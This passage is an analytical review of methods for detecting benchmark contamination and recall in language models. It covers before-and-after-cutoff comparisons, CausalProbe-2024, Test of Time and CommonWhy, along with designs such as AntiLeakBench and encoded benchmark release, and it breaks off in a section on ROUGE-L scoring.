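A model can't remember text that first appeared after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. An auditor can therefore also look for recall by comparing the model's scores on questions about events before and after that date. If recall helps, accuracy should be lower on questions about the later events, a drop researchers call post-cutoff decay.

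Suppose a model with a June 2025 cutoff correctly answers 70% of why-questions about events from early 2025 and 60% about events from late 2025. The 10-point gap measures recall only if the two sets are equally hard, the training data covers the background to both equally well, and the stated cutoff date is correct.

*Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes a model's reported training cutoff from its effective cutoff for a particular source, which is the date of the version of that source the model matches most closely. The effective cutoff for Wikipedia can be earlier than the reported one because web crawls contain old copies of its articles. A model may therefore recall most of an article but not a sentence that an editor added shortly before the reported cutoff.

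Why-questions add another difficulty, because the date that matters is when someone first published the reason. A train may crash before a model's cutoff, but investigators may not explain the crash until after the cutoff. Conversely, a Wikipedia article from last month may describe a seventeenth-century battle, even though hundreds of older books already explain its causes.

An auditor can't run this test on WikiWhy alone, because all its source sentences were in Wikipedia by 23 May 2022, before the cutoffs of nearly all current models. The auditor would have to write matching questions from newer articles.

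### Programming problems with known dates

Early tests used programming contests because they publish new problems regularly. In March 2023, the engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from the contest website Codeforces and none of ten recent easy ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* with 8,116 Codeforces problems, 1,378 of which came after GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff.

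Besides comparing the two averages, they counted how often each problem was mentioned in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how often it might have appeared in a model's training data. They then tested whether this count predicted success, controlling for the difficulty rating that Codeforces gives each problem. Among problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of GPT-4 passing a test case. For later problems, the estimated change was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4% to 1.4%.

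The disappearance of the link with GitHub is better evidence of recall than a fall in the average score. If the newer problems were harder, GPT-4 would solve fewer of them, but that would not obviously remove the link. The other results are weaker evidence. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimated effect was 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after it, but the second estimate is too uncertain to rule out an unchanged effect. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, neither model solved any of the newer problems, so the effect after the cutoff could not be estimated.

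An auditor could adapt this method to why-questions by counting the web pages that repeat each reason. If the count predicted accuracy only for reasons published before the cutoff, recall would be a likely explanation.

Roberts and colleagues used websites with problems from before and after the cutoff because separate datasets may differ in many ways besides their dates. However, the best-known cutoff comparison for causal questions relies on separate datasets.

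### CausalProbe-2024

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024) introduced CausalProbe-2024, a benchmark built from BBC and Guardian articles dated 1 January to 29 April 2024. The four models tested had training cutoffs between September 2021 and August 2023, so none could have trained on the articles.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the multiple-choice questions. For the easier set, CausalProbe-E, it imitated examples from an existing collection of causal questions. For the harder set, CausalProbe-H, it summarised an article, extracted true cause-and-effect pairs, and invented false pairs to use as wrong answers. Each set has 3,461 questions.

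The researchers compared the results with scores on three earlier benchmarks. COPA contains everyday causal questions based on texts from before 2011. Crowdworkers wrote e-CARE from statements of general knowledge collected before 2020. CausalNet is more recent and consists of scenarios written by ChatGPT.

| Accuracy | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
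| COPA | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe-E | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe-H | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

All four models did worst on the two new sets. The researchers attribute this mainly to how recent the articles are and conclude that the models rely on causal knowledge from their training data and can't infer new causes.

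The researchers describe performance as falling steadily as the source texts get newer, but the scores don't support this very well. Three of the four models scored 7 to 8 points higher on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE. The researchers suspect that CausalNet resembles ChatGPT's training data, which might explain the higher scores. If so, a benchmark's date is a poor guide to how familiar its content is to a model.

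Every model scored 5 to 7 points lower on CausalProbe-H than on CausalProbe-E, although both sets come from the same articles. The gap must therefore come from how GPT-3.5 wrote the questions, probably from the misleading wrong answers, and not from freshness. Similar differences in how the questions were written could account for part of the gap between CausalProbe and the older benchmarks.

Guessing may matter too. COPA and e-CARE offer two options per question, so a random guess is right half the time. CausalProbe's questions probably offer four, since a third version of the benchmark has up to four correct options per question and a similar format. A standard correction for guessing is:

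corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

With four options, Llama 3 would have a corrected score of 62% on CausalProbe-E, compared with 56% on e-CARE. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 would also do better on CausalProbe-E than on e-CARE, and only Claude 3 Opus would do worse. Llama 2's drop from COPA would almost disappear. The other three models would still fall by about 25 to 31 points, but COPA is a fairly easy test.

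Some of the questions may also be faulty. Seventeen volunteers, all with at least a master's degree, each answered 20 questions from CausalProbe-H and averaged 87%. The researchers later gave each of 260 questions to three volunteers and kept the 232 that at least two answered correctly. Claude 3 Opus scored 73.3% on these, about four points above its score on the full set, so faulty questions explain only a small part of its low score.

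CausalProbe's questions come with a short background passage, which the older benchmarks lack. The passage should make it matter less that a model wasn't trained on the news story. The passages did raise scores, but the models still scored lower on these questions than on the older ones. The questions themselves are therefore a likely cause of the lower scores, although a model might also make better use of a passage when it was trained on the story.

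A better comparison would use the same method to write questions from BBC and Guardian articles from, say, 2019, with the same model, instructions and number of options. A drop in scores from the 2019 questions to the 2024 questions would be much harder to attribute to the format.

### A freshness check that points the wrong way

The researchers also used Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, to check that CausalProbe was new to the models. They report the result as a negative log-likelihood, so a higher number means that the model found those tokens less likely. These are the results for Llama 3, using the least likely 20% of tokens:

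| Benchmark | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| COPA | 12.21 |
| e-CARE | 12.98 |
| CausalNet | 9.45 |
| CausalProbe-E | 7.29 |
| CausalProbe-H | 7.77 |

Under the method's premise, which the paper quotes in its appendix, lower values are a sign that a benchmark is more familiar to the model. The paper instead treats them as a sign of freshness and concludes that CausalProbe is the freshest. Under the method's premise, the values suggest that CausalProbe is more familiar to Llama 3 than COPA is.

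Llama 3's cutoff was March 2023 and CausalProbe's articles came out in 2024, so the low values are not evidence that the model trained on the benchmark. They more likely reflect how the questions were written. A language model wrote the questions in CausalProbe and CausalNet, and such prose may be easy for another language model to predict. COPA's questions are very short and give the model little context for predicting the next word. The check seems to have measured these differences in style and length, so the claim that CausalProbe is fresh rests on the dates of its articles.

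*CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) built new tasks from 1,200 CausalProbe-H questions and tested 18 newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 answered more than 99% of the basic causal questions correctly, averaged over four versions. By then, the articles behind the questions were probably old enough to be in these models' training data, but recall can't fully explain their scores. One of the four versions replaced a real name with an invented word, and the models could not have averaged so high without getting about 99% of that version right too. The benchmark also has harder tasks, such as judging whether a causal chain is valid, and the best overall score was 71.4%.

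### Keeping the source and changing the question

CausalProbe and the older benchmarks differ in source and format. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) kept the source the same and changed the kind of question. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv, a public repository of research papers, between May 2023 and June 2025. The eight models in their main test had training cutoffs within this period, from October 2023 to January 2025.

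OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote questions from theorems in the papers. Each question had a single correct answer and needed more than five steps of reasoning. The researchers discarded trivial, duplicate and faulty questions, which left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers.

Averaged over the eight models and two subjects, accuracy was 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from after the cutoff than on those from before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78. In physics, all eight models scored higher on the later questions. In mathematics, six did, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.2 points lower and o3-mini 3.5 points lower.

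The confidence interval is probably too narrow. It treats the 16 results as independent, but the models answered the same questions, so a change in difficulty over time would affect all 16 results together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that newer papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier.

The o4-mini model then wrote cloze (fill-in-the-blank) questions by removing five important terms from each paper's abstract and leaving the rest of the wording intact. A separate copy of o4-mini judged the answers and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 500.

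The clearest decay was on papers from RealMath, an earlier benchmark whose original, model-written mathematics questions had also shown no decay. On cloze questions made from the abstracts of those papers, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 3.8 points, Llama 3.1 405B's by 5.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 3.5.

The falls were smaller on 400 of the newly collected papers. Three models answered both kinds of question about this collection, which allows a more direct comparison:

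| Change in accuracy after the cutoff | Model-written, mathematics | Model-written, physics | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +1.6 points | +3.7 points | −0.7 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 points | +5.1 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 points | +2.5 points | −1.5 points |

The pattern is consistent, but the cloze results could easily be due to chance. Five blanks in each of 400 abstracts make 2,000 answers. Even if these were split evenly between abstracts from before and after the cutoff, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points, larger than any of the three falls. When the researchers scored the answers with BLEU instead, Llama 4 Scout's score rose slightly.

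The two kinds of question also test different abilities. In a cloze question, the model has to supply a missing term, and it may fail because the term is new or comes from a line of research poorly covered in its training data. A multi-step problem requires deriving a result, and remembering the abstract may not help much. The comparison therefore keeps the source constant but changes both the task and the wording.

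### Rewording the same questions

Two further experiments in *Test of Time* come closer to isolating the effect of wording. One used LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems on which earlier researchers had found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less accurate on problems published after their training cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite the descriptions of 400 problems, change the names and alter the values in the test examples, but keep the method of solution. A problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target, for instance, became one about finding two weights in a list. The decline after the cutoff was no longer clear on the rewritten problems.

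This fits the view that the original wording had prompted the models to recall solutions. A model that had memorised only the general method should have kept its advantage, since the method hadn't changed. But the results appear only as a graph without margins of error, and the test used just two models.

In the experiment closest to WikiWhy, researchers made multiple-choice questions from dated event descriptions in Wikipedia's archive of current events. They then had o4-mini reword each question without changing the options or the answer.

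| Change in accuracy after the cutoff | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

Rewording reduced the decay for GPT-3.5 Turbo and reversed the small decay for GPT-4, but about two-thirds of the decay remained for GPT-4o-mini. Some remaining decay would be expected if the models had memorized facts as well as Wikipedia's wording. Training data can't include the outcome of an event after the cutoff, so rewording shouldn't close the gap entirely unless the model can predict the answer from the question.

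Results on WikiWhy should resemble those on the original Wikipedia questions more than those on the model-written mathematics problems, because each WikiWhy question restates an effect from a Wikipedia passage. But a why-question repeats far less of its source text than a cloze question, which repeats nearly the whole abstract, so any effect of exact wording may be weaker.

### Tracing answers to training documents

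Zhang and colleagues also looked for a direct link between questions and training documents. They used OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data, and chose 40 papers they knew were in that data. For each paper they wrote one cloze question and one multi-step question. They then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by estimated influence on the model's answers.

The estimate uses influence functions, which approximate how an answer's probability would change if a document had counted slightly more in training:

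influence(*z*) ≈ −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Here *f* is the log-probability of the answer given the question, *L* is the model's error on document *z*, and θ is the model's parameters. The symbol ∇ marks the change in parameters that would increase a quantity fastest. The matrix *G* adjusts for how sharply the error responds to different parameters, and the term λ*I*, a small multiple of the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable. Training on a document changes the parameters to reduce the error on it, and the document gets a high score if that change also makes the answer more likely.

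| Source paper's rank among the 10,000 documents | Cloze questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| In the top three | 100% | 25% |

The researchers interpret the cloze results as clear recall. The results do show a strong connection between the questions and their sources, but a cloze question repeats most of an abstract, and that shared wording alone could give the source paper a high influence score. The ranking also doesn't show whether the model filled in the blanks correctly.

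The figures for multi-step questions were lower, but the source paper still came first for 7 out of 40, compared with about one in 10,000 if documents were picked at random. Some of these matches may reflect shared subject matter, since few of the other documents would cover the same specialised topic. Still, the result gives no reason to think that rewriting a question removes all influence from its source.

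### Why stable scores don't prove the absence of memory

Zhang and colleagues state that a benchmark can be contaminated even when a test shows no decay. One reason is that a model may recall an answer only when given the question's original wording. A rewritten test will then show no decay, but the score on the original benchmark will still be inflated.

The decay can also be cancelled out if the newer questions are easier. Suppose recall adds 3 points to a model's score on older questions, but the newer questions are 5 points easier. The model will score 2 points higher on the newer questions, and the auditor will see no sign of recall. This could have happened with the physics questions, on which every model improved.

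Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show mathematically that before-and-after scores can't settle the matter alone. They separate a model's observed error, *m*, into two parts:

*m*(*x*, *g*) = *m*₀(*x*, *g*) − *L*(*x*, *g*)

In this formula, *x* is the difficulty of a question and *g* is its date relative to the cutoff, negative for earlier questions. *m*₀ is the error the model would make without remembered answers, and *L* is the reduction in error from remembering them, which is zero after the cutoff. An auditor can observe *m*₀ directly for the newer questions, but only *m*₀ − *L* for the older ones.

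If a model scores 70% on questions from both before and after its training cutoff, recall may have added nothing, or the older questions may have been harder and the model might have scored only 60% on them without recall. Without further assumptions, recall could have raised the score on the older questions by anywhere from zero to 70 points. A 70-point effect is absurd in practice, but collecting more questions of the same kind won't narrow the range.

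The opposite error is also possible, because a model can do worse on later questions for reasons unrelated to recall. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, presumably because their background knowledge was more useful for events closer to the cutoff. For a question about why a minister resigned, the training data may already cover the scandal if the resignation came a month after the cutoff, but the people involved may not appear in the data at all if it came two years later.

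The same problem affects memory tests that use Wikipedia articles from different years. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that the Pythia model's internal activity differed between older articles, which it had probably trained on, and newer ones. The paper concludes that these differences can't count as evidence of contamination, because changes in the articles over time could also have produced them.

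Recent studies that found no decay therefore need careful reading. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent fall in scores on newer exams, and would treat better results on older exams as proof of leakage. Neither pattern would be conclusive. Medical knowledge changes slowly, so a model may answer a new exam question from old textbooks.

*InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, likewise reports gradual changes and no sudden drop for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But each point on its graph averages all the problems from a given year onwards. This would make a sudden drop look more gradual, because problems from after the drop also lower the averages for earlier starting years.

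### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

A model's background knowledge should go out of date gradually, but its access to published answers should end fairly abruptly at the training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie therefore look for a jump at that date. They also compare the model with others that have different cutoffs, because a sudden change in the questions' difficulty would affect all of them.

On LiveCodeBench's original problems, GPT-4o's advantage over models with 2025 cutoffs was 9.0 percentage points smaller for problems published after its October 2023 cutoff than for earlier ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advantage shrank by a similar amount, 9.5 points, at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a statistically significant sudden change at the other dates tested. Recall explains this pattern better than gradual ageing of the models' knowledge does.

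The method can miss recall that doesn't change at the cutoff. News and encyclopedia articles about an event accumulate for months, so a model may have seen little about events just before its cutoff. The difference in accuracy at the cutoff would then be smaller, even if the model remembered many older answers. This especially affects why-questions when explanations appear long after the events.

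For WikiWhy, an auditor could write questions from older and newer Good Articles with the same instructions, and give the workers both kinds in random order. Asking each question in three ways would help separate the possible causes of a fall:

| Possible cause of lower scores on newer questions | Source's wording | Reworded question | Question with its passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the wording of older articles | Fall | Little or no fall | Little or no fall |
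| The model remembers facts from older articles | Fall | Fall | Little or no fall |
| The model knows less about recent events | Fall | Fall | Probably a smaller fall |
| The newer questions are harder | Fall | Fall | Probably a fall |

The second and third causes produce nearly the same pattern, so the auditor would still need to look for a jump at the cutoff. Detecting a jump takes many questions from a short period. For an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point jump when accuracy is around 50%, the auditor would need about 480 questions on each side of the cutoff, and more to allow for uncertainty in the comparison models. Good Articles may not contain enough reasons first published in the months around the cutoff.

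## Writing why-questions whose answers are not stated in the source

The tests described so far look for recall in existing questions. Another approach is to write new questions about reasons that nobody has put into writing, so that a model has no explanation to recall. Toroghi and colleagues did this with CommonWhy, a set of 15,000 why-questions published in May 2026. Its questions come from general rules combined with facts about particular people, places and events (called entities), whereas WikiWhy's came from sentences that stated a cause.

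The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. It stores each fact as a triple, such as "Katarina Barley; country of citizenship; Germany". This triple gives the politician's nationality but doesn't explain anything she did or didn't do.

### From a general rule to a question

Toroghi and colleagues first extracted common-sense rules by hand from three earlier datasets, StrategyQA, CREAK and CoLoTa. These contain yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and true-or-false claims. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 the rules as examples and asked it to write more. One example was that people don't need a visa to visit a museum in their own country. From this, GPT-5.1 produced the rule that people don't need a visa to attend an event in a country that exempts their fellow citizens from visas for short visits. Two annotators reviewed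 every rule the model wrote, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted.

Next they turned each rule into a question and answer with blanks, such as "Why wouldn't Person A require a visa to attend event B?" To fill the blanks, they searched Wikidata for people, events and countries that met all the rule's conditions. One result paired Barley with the 2024 Champions League final, a football match in London. They used a database for this step because language models sometimes make up facts about particular people. They then rewrote the questions in natural English, so that awkward phrasing wouldn't affect the scores.

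An effect can have several sufficient causes, so two annotators separately went through the Wikidata facts for each question and listed every cause they could find. The researchers kept the causes that both had listed. For example, Barley is also a British citizen, so she could have entered the UK without a visa even if Germans needed one. Agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee that a reference answer is right. Toroghi and colleagues also accept the answer that Barley has diplomatic status as a high-ranking government official, which is doubtful because in 2024 she was a vice-president of the European Parliament, not a diplomat or a government minister.

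### The rule behind one question

Toroghi and colleagues write each rule as a logical formula. In simplified form, it is:

*a* ∧ *P*₁ ∧ … ∧ *P*ₘ ∧ *F*₁ ∧ … ∧ *F*ₙ ⇒ *E*

Here *E* is the effect in the question and *a* is a possible cause. Each *P* is a property of the entities or a relation between them, and each *F* compares two values, such as dates. The effect follows if the cause, the properties and the comparisons all hold. (The published version, read literally, applies every property to every entity, so Barley as well as the match would have to take place in the UK.)

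| Part of the formula | Content for the Barley question |
|---|---|
| *a* | Barley is a German citizen |
| *P*₁ | The 2024 Champions League final took place in the UK |
| *P*₂ | The UK lets German citizens make short visits without a visa |
| *E* | Barley didn't need a visa to watch the final in person |

Unlike this question, the question of why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah requires comparing two years, to check that An was born after the year Choi took office.

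WikiWhy's formula has almost the same structure, but a Wikipedia sentence usually links its cause to its effect. With CommonWhy, a model's training data may contain each fact in the table many times but never connect these facts to Barley's trip to a football match. The model must still recall the facts, so a wrong answer may mean that it failed to recall Barley's nationality, not that it failed to reason.

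Toroghi and colleagues don't report searching Wikipedia or the web for their answers. Their claim that the answers are unstated rests on how they built the questions. The claim is plausible for the questions about Barley and An.

This also makes CommonWhy a different kind of test from WikiWhy. The examples in the CommonWhy paper ask why something was impossible or unnecessary, and the answer follows from a rule about age or citizenship. WikiWhy mostly asks why things happened, such as an evacuation or a director's decision to turn down a film. A model could therefore do well on one benchmark and poorly on the other.

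### Results for well-known and obscure entities

Toroghi and colleagues tested five language models and two systems that combine GPT-5.1 with Wikidata. One system, KB-Binder, turns the question into a Wikidata query. The other, KGR, has the model draft claims and then corrects them against Wikidata. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was logically equivalent to one of the reference answers.

The researchers also split the questions in half by how many Wikidata triples mention their entities. The half with fewer triples covers long-tail entities, which little has been written about.

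| System | Correct, long-tail entities | Correct, well-known entities | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.93% | 68.51% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.09% | 60.49% | 3.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.83% | 46.21% | 2.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.89% | 41.60% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.20% | 43.43% | 4.23 |
| KGR | 56.22% | 62.33% | 6.11 |
| KB-Binder | 18.48% | 20.45% | 1.97 |

All five language models now have successors, such as DeepSeek's V4 and V4.1, which appear in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of leaked benchmarks. Nobody seems to have published CommonWhy results for newer models, so these scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

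Access to Wikidata through KGR raised GPT-5.1's score by about two points on well-known entities and lowered it by about one on the others. If missing facts were GPT-5.1's main problem, one might expect a larger improvement, though KGR may be poor at finding the right facts.

Toroghi and colleagues conclude that every system does worse on long-tail entities. The gap is in that direction for all seven systems, but with 7,500 questions in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of about 1.5 points. The gaps for o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are smaller than that.

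In an earlier study, *CoLoTa*, Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) found much larger differences. They rewrote questions from StrategyQA and claims from CREAK, replacing famous entities with ones that had far fewer Wikidata triples. A question about whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were presidents became one about two council members, Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi. The language models' accuracy fell by 15 to 27 percentage points on the questions and by 20 to 42 points on the claims.

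Newer models can't fully explain CommonWhy's smaller gaps, because Llama 3.3 70B was tested on both benchmarks. Its gap on CommonWhy was 4 points, but its accuracy on CoLoTa's claims fell from 84% to 42%. Some of that fall came from declining to answer, since the model gave a verdict on 97% of the original claims but only 71% of the rewritten ones. Among the claims it answered, its accuracy fell from about 87% to 59%.

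The rest of the fall probably has several causes. StrategyQA and CREAK had been public since 2021, so the models may have trained on the original questions and answers. CoLoTa also corrected flawed questions and made some harder by adding a step, such as identifying a city from a person born there. CommonWhy's comparison is cleaner because both halves use the same rules and came out at the same time. However, splitting a dataset in half may leave many fairly obscure entities in the "well-known" half, which would shrink the gap even if fame has a large effect.

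### What the scores can't show

CommonWhy's results don't measure how much recall inflates scores on WikiWhy, because Toroghi and colleagues didn't test any models on WikiWhy. Even if they had, the comparison would be hard to interpret. For example, if o3 answered 85% of WikiWhy's questions closed-book, the 17-point difference from its CommonWhy score would reflect differences in subject matter, question type and scoring as well as recall.

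A low score doesn't prove poor reasoning either. The reference answers leave out any valid cause that only one annotator noticed, so a model that gives such a cause may be marked wrong. For example, a model could answer that An never had a chance to vote for Choi because Choi died in 2006, when An was a small child. That is reasonable, but it isn't equivalent to any of the three answers printed in the paper: that An isn't a South Korean citizen, that An was born long after Choi took office, and that Choi didn't become president through a public election. Toroghi and colleagues report no human score that would show how often careful people lose marks this way.

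GPT-5.1 helped write the rules and also took the test, so it may be unusually good at inferring them from a question. o3 still scored 8 to 11 points higher than GPT-5.1, but this advantage, if it exists, could account for part of GPT-5.1's lead of at least 13 points over the other three models. The researchers could check this by having another company's model write half the rules.

Many questions also share a rule, and a model that misses one visa question will probably miss others. The 15,000 questions therefore provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. A standard formula gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative:

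effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

*N* is the total number of questions, *m* is the number per rule, and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same rule. Toroghi and colleagues don't report how many rules they used. If there were 500 rules with 30 questions each and ρ were 0.3, the effective number of questions would be about 1,550. The margin of error on a score of 60% would rise from 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points.

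Shared rules would also make a leak more damaging. A model trained on a few hundred CommonWhy questions could learn that visa questions usually call for a nationality and voting questions for a date of birth. It would then do better on questions it had never seen, without getting better at finding the relevant rule on its own. Benchmark builders could prevent this by publishing the questions based on some rules and keeping the questions based on other rules private.

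CommonWhy is public, and public tests do end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of the test questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, with their options and answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none.

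The researchers also recalculated ERNIE's score with every leaked question marked wrong, and it fell from 98.6% to 14.2%. Only 14.6% of the questions had not visibly leaked, so ERNIE must have answered about 97% of those correctly, nearly the same rate as for the leaked ones. The drop therefore doesn't show that the leak raised the score by 84 points. Either ERNIE didn't need the leaked answers or it had also trained on the other questions.

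### Other designs and what they prevent

CommonWhy is mainly a response to source contamination. Other designs offer different protection:

| Design | Prevents recall from source texts? | Prevents leaks of the test itself? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules filled in with facts | Largely | No | A narrower type of question |
| Facts that changed after the cutoff | Until models train on newer text | Until models train on newer text | Scores are hard to compare over time |
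| Wikipedia editors' decisions | Partly | No | Tests knowledge of editing policies more than causes |
| Questions released in encoded form | No | In theory | Storage, loss of transparency and access to the model's internals |

#### Facts that changed after the cutoff

*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to build questions from recent changes in Wikidata. Many Wikidata facts have a start date, so the program can put them in order and find those that changed after a model's training cutoff. For example, Lionel Messi's team changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023. The program retrieves a version of a Wikipedia article from after the change and checks that its summary mentions both Messi and the new club. The model is then given the article and must name the team he plays for. In harder versions, it must name the team's coach, or it also receives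 up to seven irrelevant documents. Human checkers found about 97% of the benchmark's answers correct.

The benchmark is easy to update because the process is automatic. But its questions ask for facts stated in the article, so they can be answered verbatim from it. The Wikidata entries don't include Messi's reasons for moving.

Most of the models did worse on facts from after their cutoffs, and Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the earlier scores. But memory of outdated facts can also lower the later scores. On a multiple-choice version, Mistral Nemo's correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. A model that had not learned about Messi's old club would be less likely to choose it. The drop after the cutoff therefore probably overstates how much recall had helped before it.

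The questions that Wu and colleagues call strictly free of contamination may still be contaminated if an event was announced before its date in Wikidata. For example, Messi announced his move in June 2023, over a month before the start date in Wikidata. Training data that ended between those two dates could already have included the answer.

An auditor could combine these updated facts with CommonWhy's rules. For a model with a cutoff in early 2023, the auditor might ask why Messi couldn't have played for Paris Saint-Germain in September 2023, and supply an article that named his new club and the date he joined. The model would have to combine these facts with the rule that a footballer normally plays for one club at a time. Its memory of his old club would not help.

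Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, object that new questions soon enter training data once public. Benchmark builders then have to replace them, which makes it harder to compare models over several years.

#### Wikipedia editors' decisions

Kaffee and Johnson also recommend using material from after a model's training cutoff, such as FreshWiki, a collection of recently created Wikipedia articles. They note that testers can't be sure such material is new to a closed model, and therefore want developers to disclose their models' cutoff dates.

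Kaffee and Johnson also suggest building tests from the decisions editors make while maintaining Wikipedia, such as whether to delete an article or how to deal with contradictory information. They say developers typically don't train on the information these processes produce. Testers can also use it without asking editors for extra work. Kaffee and Johnson are wary of involving editors directly, because it could distract them from writing the encyclopedia and might not benefit their community.

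Deletion debates are probably the closest to why-questions, since editors give reasons for their votes. A tester could show a model a deleted article and ask why editors removed it. The reason would be in the debate, not the article. But the debates are public web pages, so the test works only if the model wasn't trained on them. A good answer would also depend more on knowing Wikipedia's policies than on understanding causes in the wider world.

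#### Questions released in encoded form

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but not learn from. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which convert each token of a question into sets of numbers called keys and values. To write an answer, the model needs only these numbers and one further set, the output of its next-to-last layer for the final token. To train on the question in the usual way, it needs the tokens themselves. Builders would therefore publish each item as:

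(*K* and *V* for every token and layer, *h*, *Y*)

*K* and *V* are the keys and values, *h* is the next-to-last layer's output, and *Y* is the reference answer in ordinary text.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose encoding benchmark questions as numbers and set three requirements for the encoding. Recovering the original question should be impractical, the model should give about the same answers as it would to the plain text, and testers should be able to convert the numbers for use with other models. Builders would encode the questions with a widely used "anchor" model, and testers would calculate a conversion to the model they wanted to test. Calculating it requires access to the tested model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed models. The paper doesn't test the whole method on a benchmark.

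The first requirement may be the hardest to meet. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can recover text from keys and values, but expect this to be much harder with newer Transformer designs. A simpler attack might still work. In a typical Transformer, the first layer's values for a token depend only on that token, so anyone with the anchor model's weights could calculate them for its whole vocabulary and look up each token of the question. Scrambling the numbers could prevent this. Al-Lawati and colleagues also suggest withholding the anchor model's weights, but their near-term method of converting between models needs those weights.

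Keys and values also take up a lot of storage. With Llama 2 7B, 100,000 tokens need 50 gigabytes, which Al-Lawati and colleagues say compression could reduce to 350 megabytes. If CommonWhy's questions average 20 tokens, the full set would need about 150 gigabytes before compression. Short why-questions would benefit much less from compression than long documents, because it keeps only 0.7% of the stored entries, which is less than one token for a 20-token question.

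Publishing the answers as ordinary text could also weaken the protection. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that a model can't connect an answer to a question it hasn't seen, which is reasonable when the answer is a single letter. But one of CommonWhy's reference answers says that An Chang-ok was born in 2003, long after Choi Kyu-hah became president in 1979. A model trained on that sentence would learn most of what it needs to answer the question. Encoding the questions would help even less with WikiWhy, because the answers would still be in Wikipedia.

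## Scoring explanations without rewarding copied wording

Models answer why-questions in free text, and the method used to score those answers can produce false evidence of recall. Most of WikiWhy's reference answers probably copy or reword Wikipedia, so a score based on similarity to the reference will be higher for a model that repeats the source sentence than for one that gives the same cause in its own words.

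Auditors mainly score explanations with ROUGE-L, BERTScore, model judges and human raters. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and F1 combines the two. Extra words in an answer lower precision and F1 but not recall, as *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so it can match "film" with "movie". A model judge is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer and gives a verdict. Human raters do the same but are slower and cost more.

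### Four answers to one question

One CommonWhy question is why Katarina Barley didn't need a visa for the Champions League final in London. Suppose the only reference answer is "She is a German citizen and Germans do not need a visa", and a model has memorised a web page containing that sentence. ROUGE-L's F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined word count of the two texts.

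| Answer | Shared words | ROUGE-L F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a German citizen and Germans do not need a visa | 12 | 1.00 | Yes, copied |
| Her German passport lets her enter Britain freely | 1 | 0.10 | Yes, reworded |
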